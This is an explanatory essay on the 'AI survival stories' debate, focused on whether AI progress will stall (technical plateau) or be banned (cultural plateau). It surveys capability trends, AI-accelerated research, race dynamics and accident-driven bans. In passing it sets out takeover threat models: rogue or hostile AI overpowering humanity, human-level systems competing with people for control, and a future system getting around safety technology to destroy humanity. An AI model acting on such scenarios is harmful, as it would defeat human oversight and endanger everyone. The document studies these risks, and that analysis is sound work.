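# Plateau survival stories: the idea that humanity survives because AI stops short of dangerous power

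## The argument that AI will destroy humanity, and four ways it could fail

A plateau survival story is a scenario in which humanity survives because artificial intelligence (AI) never becomes powerful enough to destroy it. Either the science proves too hard, or people ban the research. The term comes from *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The paper sorts the ways humanity could survive advanced AI into four main kinds, two of which are plateaus.

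A preprint of the paper was circulating by January 2025, the date on Marco Grossi's commentary *What are the odds?* (2025). The journal *Philosophy of AI* published the paper that June, and Guido Löhr, in his *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume* (2025), credits it with making explicit where disagreements about existential risk lie. In December the journal added four commentaries: Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, Leonard Dung's *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, and one by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred on automation and bans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *Responses to Critics* followed on 25 December, and the original paper went up on arXiv on 14 January 2026.

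The whole discussion hangs on a short argument, which Svarc sets out roughly like this:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that the chance of destruction is too large to ignore, and do not hold that both premises are true. Each way a premise could fail is a way humanity could survive, so they use the argument to classify survival scenarios.

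Premise one fails if AI systems never become extremely powerful. In a technical plateau, researchers never work out how to build such systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to them, and the ban lasts.

If extremely powerful AI arrives, survival depends on premise two being false. In an alignment story, the systems do not destroy humanity because their goals do not lead them to. This requires less than the word "alignment" suggests, since an AI that cares only about obscure mathematics, or that flies off into space and leaves people alone, would qualify. In an oversight story, some of the systems are hostile, and humans reliably detect and disable them. The authors raise difficulties for both, chiefly that powerful AI would compete with people for resources and control, and that no safety mechanism is reliable enough for long enough.

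Cappelen and colleagues call these the four main paths and admit some unusual exceptions, such as rescue by God or by aliens, or an AI that bungles every attempt. Dung found a more serious gap, which is that many superhuman systems might exist, most of them indifferent or hostile to human goals, with each unable to take over because the others would stop it. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. They describe the taxonomy as "conceptual engineering", the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose, and expect others to refine it. Dung's addition is a way for premise two to fail, so it doesn't change the plateau stories.

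### What counts as survival, and for how long

Several of the disputes over the paper turn on its definitions, and the definitions are not quite what a reader would guess.

The paper's time frame is a few thousand years, so a barrier that gives way in the year 2300 counts only as a delay. The authors add that their challenges could apply to shorter periods too, but the length of the period makes a great difference. If a ban on dangerous AI had one chance in a thousand of collapsing in any given year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 5 percent chance of lasting three thousand years. The constant rate is a simplification, since a ban might become safer with age as people grew used to it.

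Much of the worry about AI concerns a shorter period. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also begins his list of ways humanity could survive with a technical obstacle severe enough to halt progress before AI can overpower humanity. But he is concerned with danger in the coming decade or so, so an obstacle that lasted fifty years would largely address his fear, though it would hardly count for Cappelen and colleagues.

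"Destroyed" covers more than extinction. The authors distinguish four outcomes:

- Extinction is the complete end of human life.
- Near-extinction is a drastic fall in the human population over thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy means that AI dominates so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- Loss of control means that AI holds political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

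The paper counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, but not loss of control alone. If machines ran every government and people otherwise flourished, humanity would have survived in the paper's sense. Many readers will disagree, and the paper allows them to use their own definitions, though a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable. The line is blurry in places. The paper includes among its alignment stories a future in which AI keeps humanity in a sort of wildlife refuge, but concedes that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival.

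Vredenburgh objects that the list leaves out wellbeing. AI might compete for resources until average human wellbeing was so low that the result was on a par with extinction. Cappelen and colleagues grant the omission but doubt that it changes the odds much. They suggest that if competition led AI systems to push people down to subsistence, it would also lead them to push people below it. That seems too quick, because elsewhere in the same reply they consider AI systems that bargain over resources instead of fighting to the finish, and a bargain can leave the weaker side poor but alive. The omission also matters for plateaus. The future could be miserable even if AI plateaued, because an AI that could impoverish people but do nothing worse would not be extremely powerful in the paper's sense.

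Löhr summarises an article by Andrea Sauchelli in the same volume that questions what "humanity" means. If future AI systems counted as part of "us", or as our legitimate successors, it would no longer be clear what had to survive. Cappelen and colleagues touch on this when they consider people who upload their minds and merge with AI. They treat it as a special case of alignment, but they also quote the legal scholar Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as extinct, not as having become us.

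Then there is "extremely powerful", the phrase on which both plateau stories depend. The authors set no level of intelligence and no test score. AI is extremely powerful if it has the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. This does not make premise two true by definition, since a system can be able to destroy humanity and never do it. It does make a plateau demanding. Superhuman intelligence is not necessary for danger: millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons might be enough, a possibility the authors call supernumerosity. They also want a technical plateau to exclude AI with which terrorists could destroy humanity, as well as AI that goes rogue. (If a modest AI merely tipped an already formidable terrorist group over the edge, they allow that one might blame something other than AI.)

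Another exchange with Vredenburgh shows how demanding the definition is. She borrows from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh a distinction between decisive risks, which strike all at once as a nuclear war would, and accumulative ones, which build up the way a financial crisis does. Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau would not end existential risk, because fairly ordinary AI, spread through politics, the economy and the military, could wear down the resilience of each until some shock brought them down together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, there was no technical plateau, because the AI was powerful enough to cause extinction.

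The answer is consistent, but it means that nobody can tell whether AI has stayed below the line by examining the AI alone, because the line also depends on how widely people deploy it and how fragile their institutions are. Scientific barriers would have to stop AI at a much lower level than the word "plateau" suggests to most people, and it is not obvious that the systems of 2026 are below that level.

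### Four layers, one behind another

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model, which Grossi traces to James Reason's work on organisational accidents. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when a path runs through the holes in every layer, so humanity survives if at least one layer holds.

The AI layers only loosely resemble those in Reason's model, because they cannot all be in force together. In Covid, Grossi's example of the usual kind, governments could close borders, households could isolate a sick member, and individuals could wash their hands, all at the same time. Alignment, as defined in the paper, requires extremely powerful AI to exist, so it plays no part in a world where a plateau has held. The model therefore describes a series of fallbacks. One estimates the probability that science fails to stop dangerous AI, then the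 probability that no lasting ban comes about if science fails, then the probability that alignment fails if both plateaus have failed, and so on to oversight. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of destruction, or P(doom).

Each layer is assessed on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, for a reason that a desert island example illustrates. Suppose two companies may each send a boat for a castaway, who can board only one. If both boats come and the castaway takes the first company's, the second company also saved the castaway in a broad sense, but not in a narrow one. We don't need to settle which sense is right to estimate the castaway's chances beforehand. We only need to know how likely the first company is to send a boat, and how likely the second is to send one if the first does not.

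The same reasoning applies if dangerous AI is impossible to build and humanity, unaware of this, bans it anyway. Whether this counts as a technical plateau or a cultural one makes no difference to the estimate, because dangerous AI would not have been built even without the ban. A ban's chances matter only in worlds where dangerous AI can be built, so the ban has to hold even though people could build it.

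Research that fails for lack of money, or because the norms of the machine-learning community discourage it, is harder to classify, since strictly speaking neither a scientific barrier nor a ban has stopped it. The paper points out that science always needs investment, talent and the right norms, so the boundary between the two plateaus was never sharp, and it leaves the classification to the reader. The choice doesn't change the estimate of humanity's total chance of survival, as long as each case is counted exactly once. The paper adds that its challenges to the two plateaus also apply to these mixed cases. For example, a lack of funding would have to last for thousands of years while the rewards for building AI remained.

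Whether a plateau is classified as technical or cultural matters more when deciding what to do. Cappelen and colleagues argue that humanity has to do very little to avoid doom if the plateau is technical, but that people have to bring about a cultural plateau. It would therefore be a mistake to classify a funding drought as technical and conclude that it will happen without anyone working for it.

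It is also unclear how independent the layers are. The authors claim that each story faces challenges structurally independent of the challenges to the others. Grossi changes the island story to show what can go wrong. Suppose the first company usually sends nothing because it has no boat nearby, and the second company sometimes learns of castaways from the first company's crews. If the first company sends nothing, rescue by the second is now less likely too. Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct when the layers are connected, but the answer can be wrong if the number for each layer is chosen as if the others had no bearing on it. Grossi's main example is that people would probably use other AI to help oversee powerful AI, so a failure of alignment would also cause part of oversight to fail. The two plateaus may well be linked in a similar way, because the easier the science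 turns out to be, the more people a ban has to restrain.

### Who has to prove what

Most earlier writing on the subject starts with the argument that AI will destroy humanity. Joe Carlsmith in 2022 and Dung in 2024 each built a series of premises that ends in catastrophe. The natural response is to call such arguments speculative, as *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) does when it dismisses the existential-risk thesis as "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble".

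Starting from survival makes that response harder to rest on. If AI is not going to destroy humanity, something has to prevent it, and the sceptic must now say what. Will the science stall, or will governments ban it? Will the machines turn out harmless, or will people keep them in check? Each answer is a prediction about the next few thousand years, and each is open to the charge of speculation that sceptics bring against stories of doom. Cappelen and colleagues say outright that this puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. (They have other uses for the taxonomy as well: it yields a way of estimating P(doom), and it shows that different hopes call for different safety work.)

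Commentators disagree about how far the paper shifts the burden of proof. Vredenburgh takes it to recommend that decision-makers start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then look for ways out. Dung reads it more modestly, as saying that neither side may treat its own view as the default and that each should be confident only once it has strong arguments. Dung's reading is easier to defend. A critic who says only that nobody has established premise two is undecided about the future, and so doesn't have to explain how humanity survives. A critic who feels sure that humanity will survive does have to explain how, because that confidence requires being sure that at least one of the premises is false.

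Svarc would put part of the burden of proof back on the argument's defenders. He complains that the paper never gives a concrete mechanism by which conflict between humans and AI would lead to the destruction of humanity, and the paper explicitly leaves aside exactly how AI would do it. He is criticizing premise two, but the gap also affects premise one. Without some idea of how AI might destroy humanity, it is hard to say which capabilities a plateau would have to rule out.

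Even so, the demand for a survival story has some force, as the bubble argument shows. Suppose *Humanity in the Age of AI* is right that there is a bubble, and it bursts. Investment would dry up and research would slow. But the dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many investors without stopping the internet, and an AI crash would leave behind the published methods, the trained researchers and most of the reasons for wanting the technology. A sceptic who expects AI to stay harmless for a few thousand years needs a further reason to think the science itself will stop.

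## Technical plateau: whether science will stop AI short of dangerous power

One doubt about how far AI can advance is that intelligence may not be a single quantity, a worry the philosopher David Chalmers discussed in a 2010 essay on the singularity. As Cappelen and colleagues explain it, intelligence includes learning, reasoning, problem-solving, language and creativity, and it isn't clear that these combine into a single property that a system can have more or less of. If they don't, engineers could build machines that beat people at one well-defined task after another, but it would have no clear meaning to call any of them more intelligent overall.

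Chalmers thought the argument for runaway progress didn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some capacity, such as skill at designing AI systems, that lets a machine build successors with more of the same capacity, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. Considering speed also avoids the need for a single measure of intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's example of a being that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. In any case, danger depends on particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen or running a military campaign, rather than on an overall score.

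The worry is stronger as a point about measurement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of "better", as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". Without such a scale, nobody can strictly say that AI progress is exponential or that it is stalling.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a runaway process needs growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that there is little reason to expect this. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have produced much more modest gains in what computers can do.

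The futurist Ramez Naam raises a similar doubt in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if a 10 percent improvement in AI yields enough extra research for a further improvement of 1 to 2 percent, and later improvements keep shrinking in the same proportion, the total gain is between 11 and 12.5 percent. Progress would continue as companies added chips and staff, and the loop would amplify it slightly.

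Other sceptics doubt that making language models bigger will produce general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that it will take a fundamentally new architecture, because the ability to plan does not come from scale. Some also worry that developers will run out of human writing to train on, and that models learn badly from text produced by other models.

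Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. The panel's findings in November 2026 gave some support to the idea of a technical plateau. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks the approach is now short of new, high-quality data, and that computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel still expects progress to continue, with the next phase relying on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

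### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues' first reply is recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems are roughly as good as people at AI research, developers can use them to improve AI. Each improvement also makes further improvements come faster, so growth could be exponential.

Whether growth would be exponential depends on how fast the returns to research diminish. In a toy model, let *A* stand for capability and let it grow at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *c* is a positive constant and *p* measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a literal singularity. If *p* is less than 1, as Thorstad's and Naam's objections suggest, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but *A* keeps growing without limit and never plateaus. With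 *p* at one half, for example, *A* grows as the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

So someone can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect extremely powerful AI. Naam himself expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

Another objection is supernumerosity, the danger from sheer numbers of human-level systems in positions of control. A barrier that kept AI from becoming much cleverer than humans would not prevent a strategic competition between those systems and people. To prevent it, the barrier would have to lie below human level or make human-level systems too expensive to run in large numbers. It is hard to believe that a law of nature sets a barrier below human level, because human brains exist. Chalmers similarly argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so it would be odd if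 engineers with foresight could never do it.

Science alone can't bring about supernumerosity, because people also have to put the machines in charge. That requirement is arguably a matter of politics and business. It doesn't support the idea of a technical plateau, which is supposed to protect humanity whatever people decide.

The remaining reply is that human-level AI is already on its way. Cappelen and colleagues' evidence for this is now dated. They cite scaling laws from 2020, under which a language model's accuracy improves predictably with the computing power used in training, and work from 2022 in which larger models tended to develop new abilities nonlinearly. They infer that massive increases in computing power could bring models close to perfect accuracy and make them better at long-term planning.

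Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, has since explained why that picture is incomplete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. This measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and science problems and developers reward its successes.

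The omission matters, as the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, show. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse score (137 against 149). Scaling up pretraining is therefore no longer the only way to make a model more capable.

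Kaplan also reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This weakens the arguments that scarce data or expensive computing power will cause a plateau, because recent gains have not come mainly from using more of either. It doesn't refute them, since Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

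Marcus can take some credit here. Bigger language models did need something added to them. Developers went and added it.

### What companies and evaluators measured in late 2026

The length of tasks that AI models can complete is growing rapidly, without the slowdown one would expect if progress were about to stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

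The trend is more reliable than the individual time-horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At METR's doubling rate, that amounts to a little over four months of progress.

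A more serious limitation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the results of two. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress on tasks with hard-to-verify answers may not have sped up as much. If there is a barrier in sight, it is probably in tasks like these. They include AI research itself, where someone has to choose a direction long before anyone can check whether the choice was good.

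AI looks less capable in figures from real work inside the companies than in METR's. In its November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

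Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this gap by comparing real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons that he extrapolates from METR's data, using a success threshold of 80 percent instead of 50 percent. The extrapolation for the best models of September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons are about twelve and nine minutes. The comparison is harsh because real work includes tasks that nobody could finish as set, and even a fairly small share of those can keep the success rate below 80 percent however good the model is. Naam is still right that the 27-hour figure shouldn't be read as the length of job that a company can hand over without supervision. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so the gap is evidence that performance is low, not that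 it has plateaued.

The companies differ on whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

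METR reached a different result at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It also observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

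*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour would have to increase if METR is right. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If both had contributed equally, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The required increase keeps growing because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

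This calculation already includes diminishing returns, the centre of Thorstad's case. They make the speed-up require more resources, but they have not prevented it, at least at one company for one year. Google's result may not generalise, but Google did find a steady rise, and a plateau would require that rise to stop.

### Slowing, changing method and stopping for good

Sceptics of AI progress often make quite different claims. One is that progress will slow down, and Naam's two essays, Google's finding and most of Thorstad's argument are relevant to that. Another is that the present method will fail, which Marcus believes and the AI100 panel partly believes. A technical plateau requires a third claim, that no method will succeed for thousands of years. The only argument so far for this third claim is the worry that superintelligence may not be coherent, and that worry doesn't apply to supernumerosity.

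Cappelen and colleagues see the difference. They answer the doubts about scaling and data by saying that these may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. That is a good answer, but it means their argument here depends on the long time frame rather than on their evidence about scaling.

A little arithmetic shows how much the time frame can carry. Let *q* be the probability that dangerous AI is impossible to build at any price humanity could pay. If it is possible, let *h* be the chance that researchers find out how in any given century. The probability of a plateau lasting thirty centuries is then

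*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)<sup>30</sup>.

If *h* is 10 percent, the last factor is about 4 percent, so nearly all the probability of a plateau comes from *q*. If *h* is 2 percent, the last factor is about 55 percent, but few people who have watched the field since 2020 would put the chance of success in a century as low as 2 percent.

The time frame doesn't change *q*, because waiting three thousand years doesn't make an impossible thing possible. The case that dangerous AI can be built at all therefore needs separate evidence. Human brains provide much of that evidence, and the trend in capabilities provides some more.

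The formula also assumes that *h* stays the same, and a plateau defender's best reply is to deny this. Suppose researchers use up the good ideas early, so that the chance of success per century starts at 10 percent and halves every century. Then the probability that they never succeed is about 81 percent. "Ideas get harder to find" would have to mean this to support a technical plateau, which is a much stronger claim than economists or Naam need when they use the phrase. In 2026 the field shows few signs of exhaustion, and AI systems are adding to the supply of research labour, which makes the claim less plausible.

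If the concern is only the next twenty years, the paper's time frame doesn't support its argument, and Marcus's objections and AI's weakness at judgment count for more. But the evidence in late 2026 is much better than what was available when the paper was written, and it makes a near-term stall look unlikely, though far from impossible.

### How low the ceiling has to be

AI will surely level off somewhere. If each further step takes exponentially more resources, as Naam argues, there eventually won't be enough chips or energy for the next one. But for a technical plateau to save humanity, AI must level off before it can destroy us, and diminishing returns don't imply that it will.

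The plateau also has to be low enough to rule out both rogue AI and misuse by terrorists, which require different abilities. A rogue system would have to form long plans and carry them out against opposition, so the poor judgment that METR found would be a serious handicap. Terrorists have their own goals and some judgment, and might need only expert help with the parts they can't do. An AI that was very bad at choosing a research direction could still be very good at giving that help. A limit on open-ended judgment might therefore prevent rogue AI but not misuse by terrorists, in which case the plateau would not protect humanity.

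Even a ceiling low enough for both would leave the accumulative risk that Vredenburgh describes, which might build up unnoticed, as it did in banking. For decades before the financial crisis, deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures caused little trouble and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked robust until reserves fell past a tipping point, and institutions that rely on AI could look just as robust while their risk grows.

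Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction in this way would not have plateaued. This preserves the link between a plateau and survival, but it makes whether AI has plateaued depend on what happens later. If weak AI destroys humanity in 2600, then there was no plateau in 2026, even though the technology in 2026 may be identical to that in a world where humanity survived. Strictly, their test is whether AI *could* destroy humanity, so a world where humanity survived only by luck wouldn't count as a plateau either. But what AI could do depends on how fragile institutions become, which has little to do with whether the science is too difficult.

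This makes the probability harder to estimate. METR's time horizons and Google's capability index are evidence about how good AI will get, but they barely help predict how much cash banks will hold, or the equivalent for armies and parliaments. A single probability for a technical plateau in this sense combines both forecasts, so readers who disagree with it can't tell which forecast they disagree with.

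A clearer approach would be to fix a level of capability in advance, then ask how likely AI is to stay below it for good and how likely weak AI is to ruin humanity anyway in that case. If, for illustration, the first probability is 20 percent and the second is 25 percent, the chance of a plateau that saves humanity is 15 percent. Evidence about AI mainly helps to estimate the first probability. Estimating the second would require something like the stress tests that central banks adopted after the financial crisis, applied to the institutions that rely on AI. Vredenburgh notes that the methods for this still need to be developed.

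## Cultural plateau: whether humanity could ban dangerous AI and keep the ban

If no scientific barrier keeps AI from reaching dangerous power, people could still choose to stop it. Cappelen and colleagues require much more of that choice than most campaigners for a pause do. A cultural plateau has to protect humanity for thousands of years, so the ban has to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody able to break it has enough reason to do so. A ten-year moratorium wouldn't count as a cultural plateau, though it might give alignment researchers more time.

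They consider three scopes for a ban. The narrowest would allow present systems but forbid research into stronger ones, perhaps drawing the line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. That line is fuzzy, and it moves, since a treaty that allowed "present systems" would permit much more if governments signed it today than if they had signed it when the paper first circulated.

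A wider ban would cover all machine learning, on the ground that the danger comes from optimization algorithms, which every machine-learning system uses. The widest would cover artificial computation itself, for example by outlawing programming languages. These bans have clearer boundaries, but people would have to give up much more. They would lose spam filters and machine translation under a ban on machine learning, and most of the modern economy under a ban on programming. It is hard to imagine people keeping the latter ban for a century, let alone thirty centuries.

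Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons. A taboo might also develop, like those against human cloning and eugenics. Both comparisons make an AI ban look somewhat easier than it would be, since few countries or companies think they need nerve gas or clones to prosper.

The remaining method is to control the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. These chips are scarce and very hard to make. Manufacturers could build in monitoring that restricts how buyers use them, or governments could forbid any chip capable of training a dangerous model. Cappelen and colleagues point out that careful controls would let relatively safe research continue.

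Chip controls look like the most practical option for the next decade or two, but they would have to keep getting stricter, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a fixed limit on computing power would permit a model that once needed 243 times the limit. A lasting ban would therefore also have to restrict research into algorithms, which is much harder to detect than chip manufacturing.

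### Why nobody stops first

Governments are unlikely to ban AI while they disagree about whether it threatens humanity. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that states can make industry do what they want in an emergency such as a world war. He said AI had produced no emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

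AI's benefits also make a ban harder to pass and keep. AI has obvious commercial uses, and many engineers want to build more powerful systems because they enjoy it. The temptation may grow as people come to depend on AI in their private lives and in the economy. Cappelen and colleagues call this the problem of points of no return. By 2050, people might find a ban almost unthinkable, even if it would only have been expensive in 2026.

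Then there is the race. Even governments that agreed AI was too dangerous might fail to ban it, because whoever builds it collects the rewards while everyone shares the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries can each build powerful AI. Building is worth 15 to the country that does it, and each programme adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each country 100. The first country's expected results are then:

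| | The other country stops | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 0 | −10 |
| **It builds** | 5 | −5 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up at −5, though both could have had 0.

The result depends on the size of the risk. If each programme added 20 points of risk instead of 10, building would do the builder more harm than good, and each country would stop without needing a treaty. Convincing governments of the danger might therefore also end the race. But this works only if the risks add together. If a rival's AI will probably destroy everyone anyway, a country's own programme adds little to the danger, so even a government terrified of AI may still want to build it first.

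### Can reflection produce a ban?

In one route to a ban, which Cappelen and colleagues call sophisticated reflection, the major governments conclude after long public debate that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. They might reach this conclusion for moral reasons, and Cappelen and colleagues cite the end of chattel slavery as a precedent. They might also reach it out of self-interest, because new AI threatens their position at the top of the current order. The end of slavery suggests that moral argument can work, but abolitionists could point to millions of living victims, while opponents of AI have to warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

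Vredenburgh doubts that reflection would lead even careful politicians to a ban. European regulators often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a decision-maker shouldn't choose a policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't settle how many choices to consider together, which complicates its apparent support for banning AI that might cause extinction.

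Suppose developers release a hundred successive systems, each adding an independent 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of about 18 percent, which any cautious government should refuse. But nobody decides on all hundred at once. Each release brings large benefits and a tiny extra risk, so the principle permits the release and, Vredenburgh thinks, may even require it. Knowing that the total is near the threshold doesn't help much, because the threshold is vague and one more system never seems to push the total over it. Politicians will choose the scope for other reasons, and their record on climate change suggests that they will choose a short one.

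In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept this as a description of politics. They add that a cautious Europe could do little alone, since the United States and China would carry on. But they think the principle, ideally applied, would require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes later development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI. A far-sighted decision-maker should therefore count some of the later risk against this year's step. Also, a risk that keeps rising must eventually pass whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

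The argument about later risk is better than the argument about thresholds because it gives a reason to refuse a particular step, which Vredenburgh says is missing. It is weaker in a race, though, since a government can reply that the later steps will happen whether or not it takes this one. The argument about thresholds proves only that a ban will be warranted at some time, and by then the point of no return may have passed.

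Cappelen and colleagues also mention that future AI systems might not want to improve themselves, and might persuade humanity to ban the research.

### What would make an accident count

The paper describes accidents, or warning shots, as a more hopeful route to a ban. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous. It could also help rival governments stop racing by creating a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out. If an AI with a particular capability caused a disaster, a ban on that capability would be an obvious one to agree on.

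Cappelen and colleagues think three features of an accident affect whether it would lead to a ban on AI. The first is its size. If AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban it, whereas a very small accident would change little. But small accidents are much more likely than huge ones, so the chance of a ban depends on whether medium-sized accidents are both likely enough and shocking enough. Second, AI must clearly be the cause, because people will be tempted to blame human error. Third, the accident must not have an easy fix, or developers will remove the faulty feature and continue.

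A near-accident might be enough to prompt a ban if people believed that disaster had been close. The authors even consider a fake one, staged by supporters of a ban, though they don't recommend it. A ban that rested on a hoax would be at risk as soon as someone exposed the hoax.

The precedents they cite are weaker than they first appear. One is the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships. The 1937 fire did end passenger travel by large rigid airship, but aeroplanes were already taking over long-distance travel, and the US Navy kept flying smaller airships through the Second World War. A ban on AI would require governments to forbid a technology that people badly want and can't replace, which no government had to do with airships.

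They also write that nobody has built an American nuclear power plant "from scratch" since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is misleading unless "from scratch" means on a new site, because two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 at a plant in Georgia that already had two older ones. American utilities had also been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, so the accident doesn't explain the whole decline.

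Nuclear power is still the more useful comparison, because the public feared it for decades. But France kept building reactors through the 1980s, and China is building many now. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it to supply Microsoft's data centres. A scare can hold a technology back in one country for a generation or two without producing anything like a global plateau.

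Cappelen and colleagues give counterexamples of their own. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting devices. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that none of their successful precedents has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

Vredenburgh adds that accidents are a poor guide to dangers that build up over time, as those in banking did. Institutions might already be too fragile to survive the first AI accident large enough to alarm anyone.

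### The city that safety research saves

If accidents could prompt a ban on dangerous AI, safety research that prevents accidents could make humanity less likely to survive. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with what they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody intervenes to halt AI development. By 2040 the laboratories have built a system that can get around the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research in time.

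So preventing an accident can have the hidden effect of making a ban less likely. The authors don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, since preventing it also prevents the harm, and a single accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend more work on accident leveraging, which means preparing to use any accident that does occur to build support for a ban. Advocates would blame the whole industry and resist attempts to pin the accident on a few bad actors.

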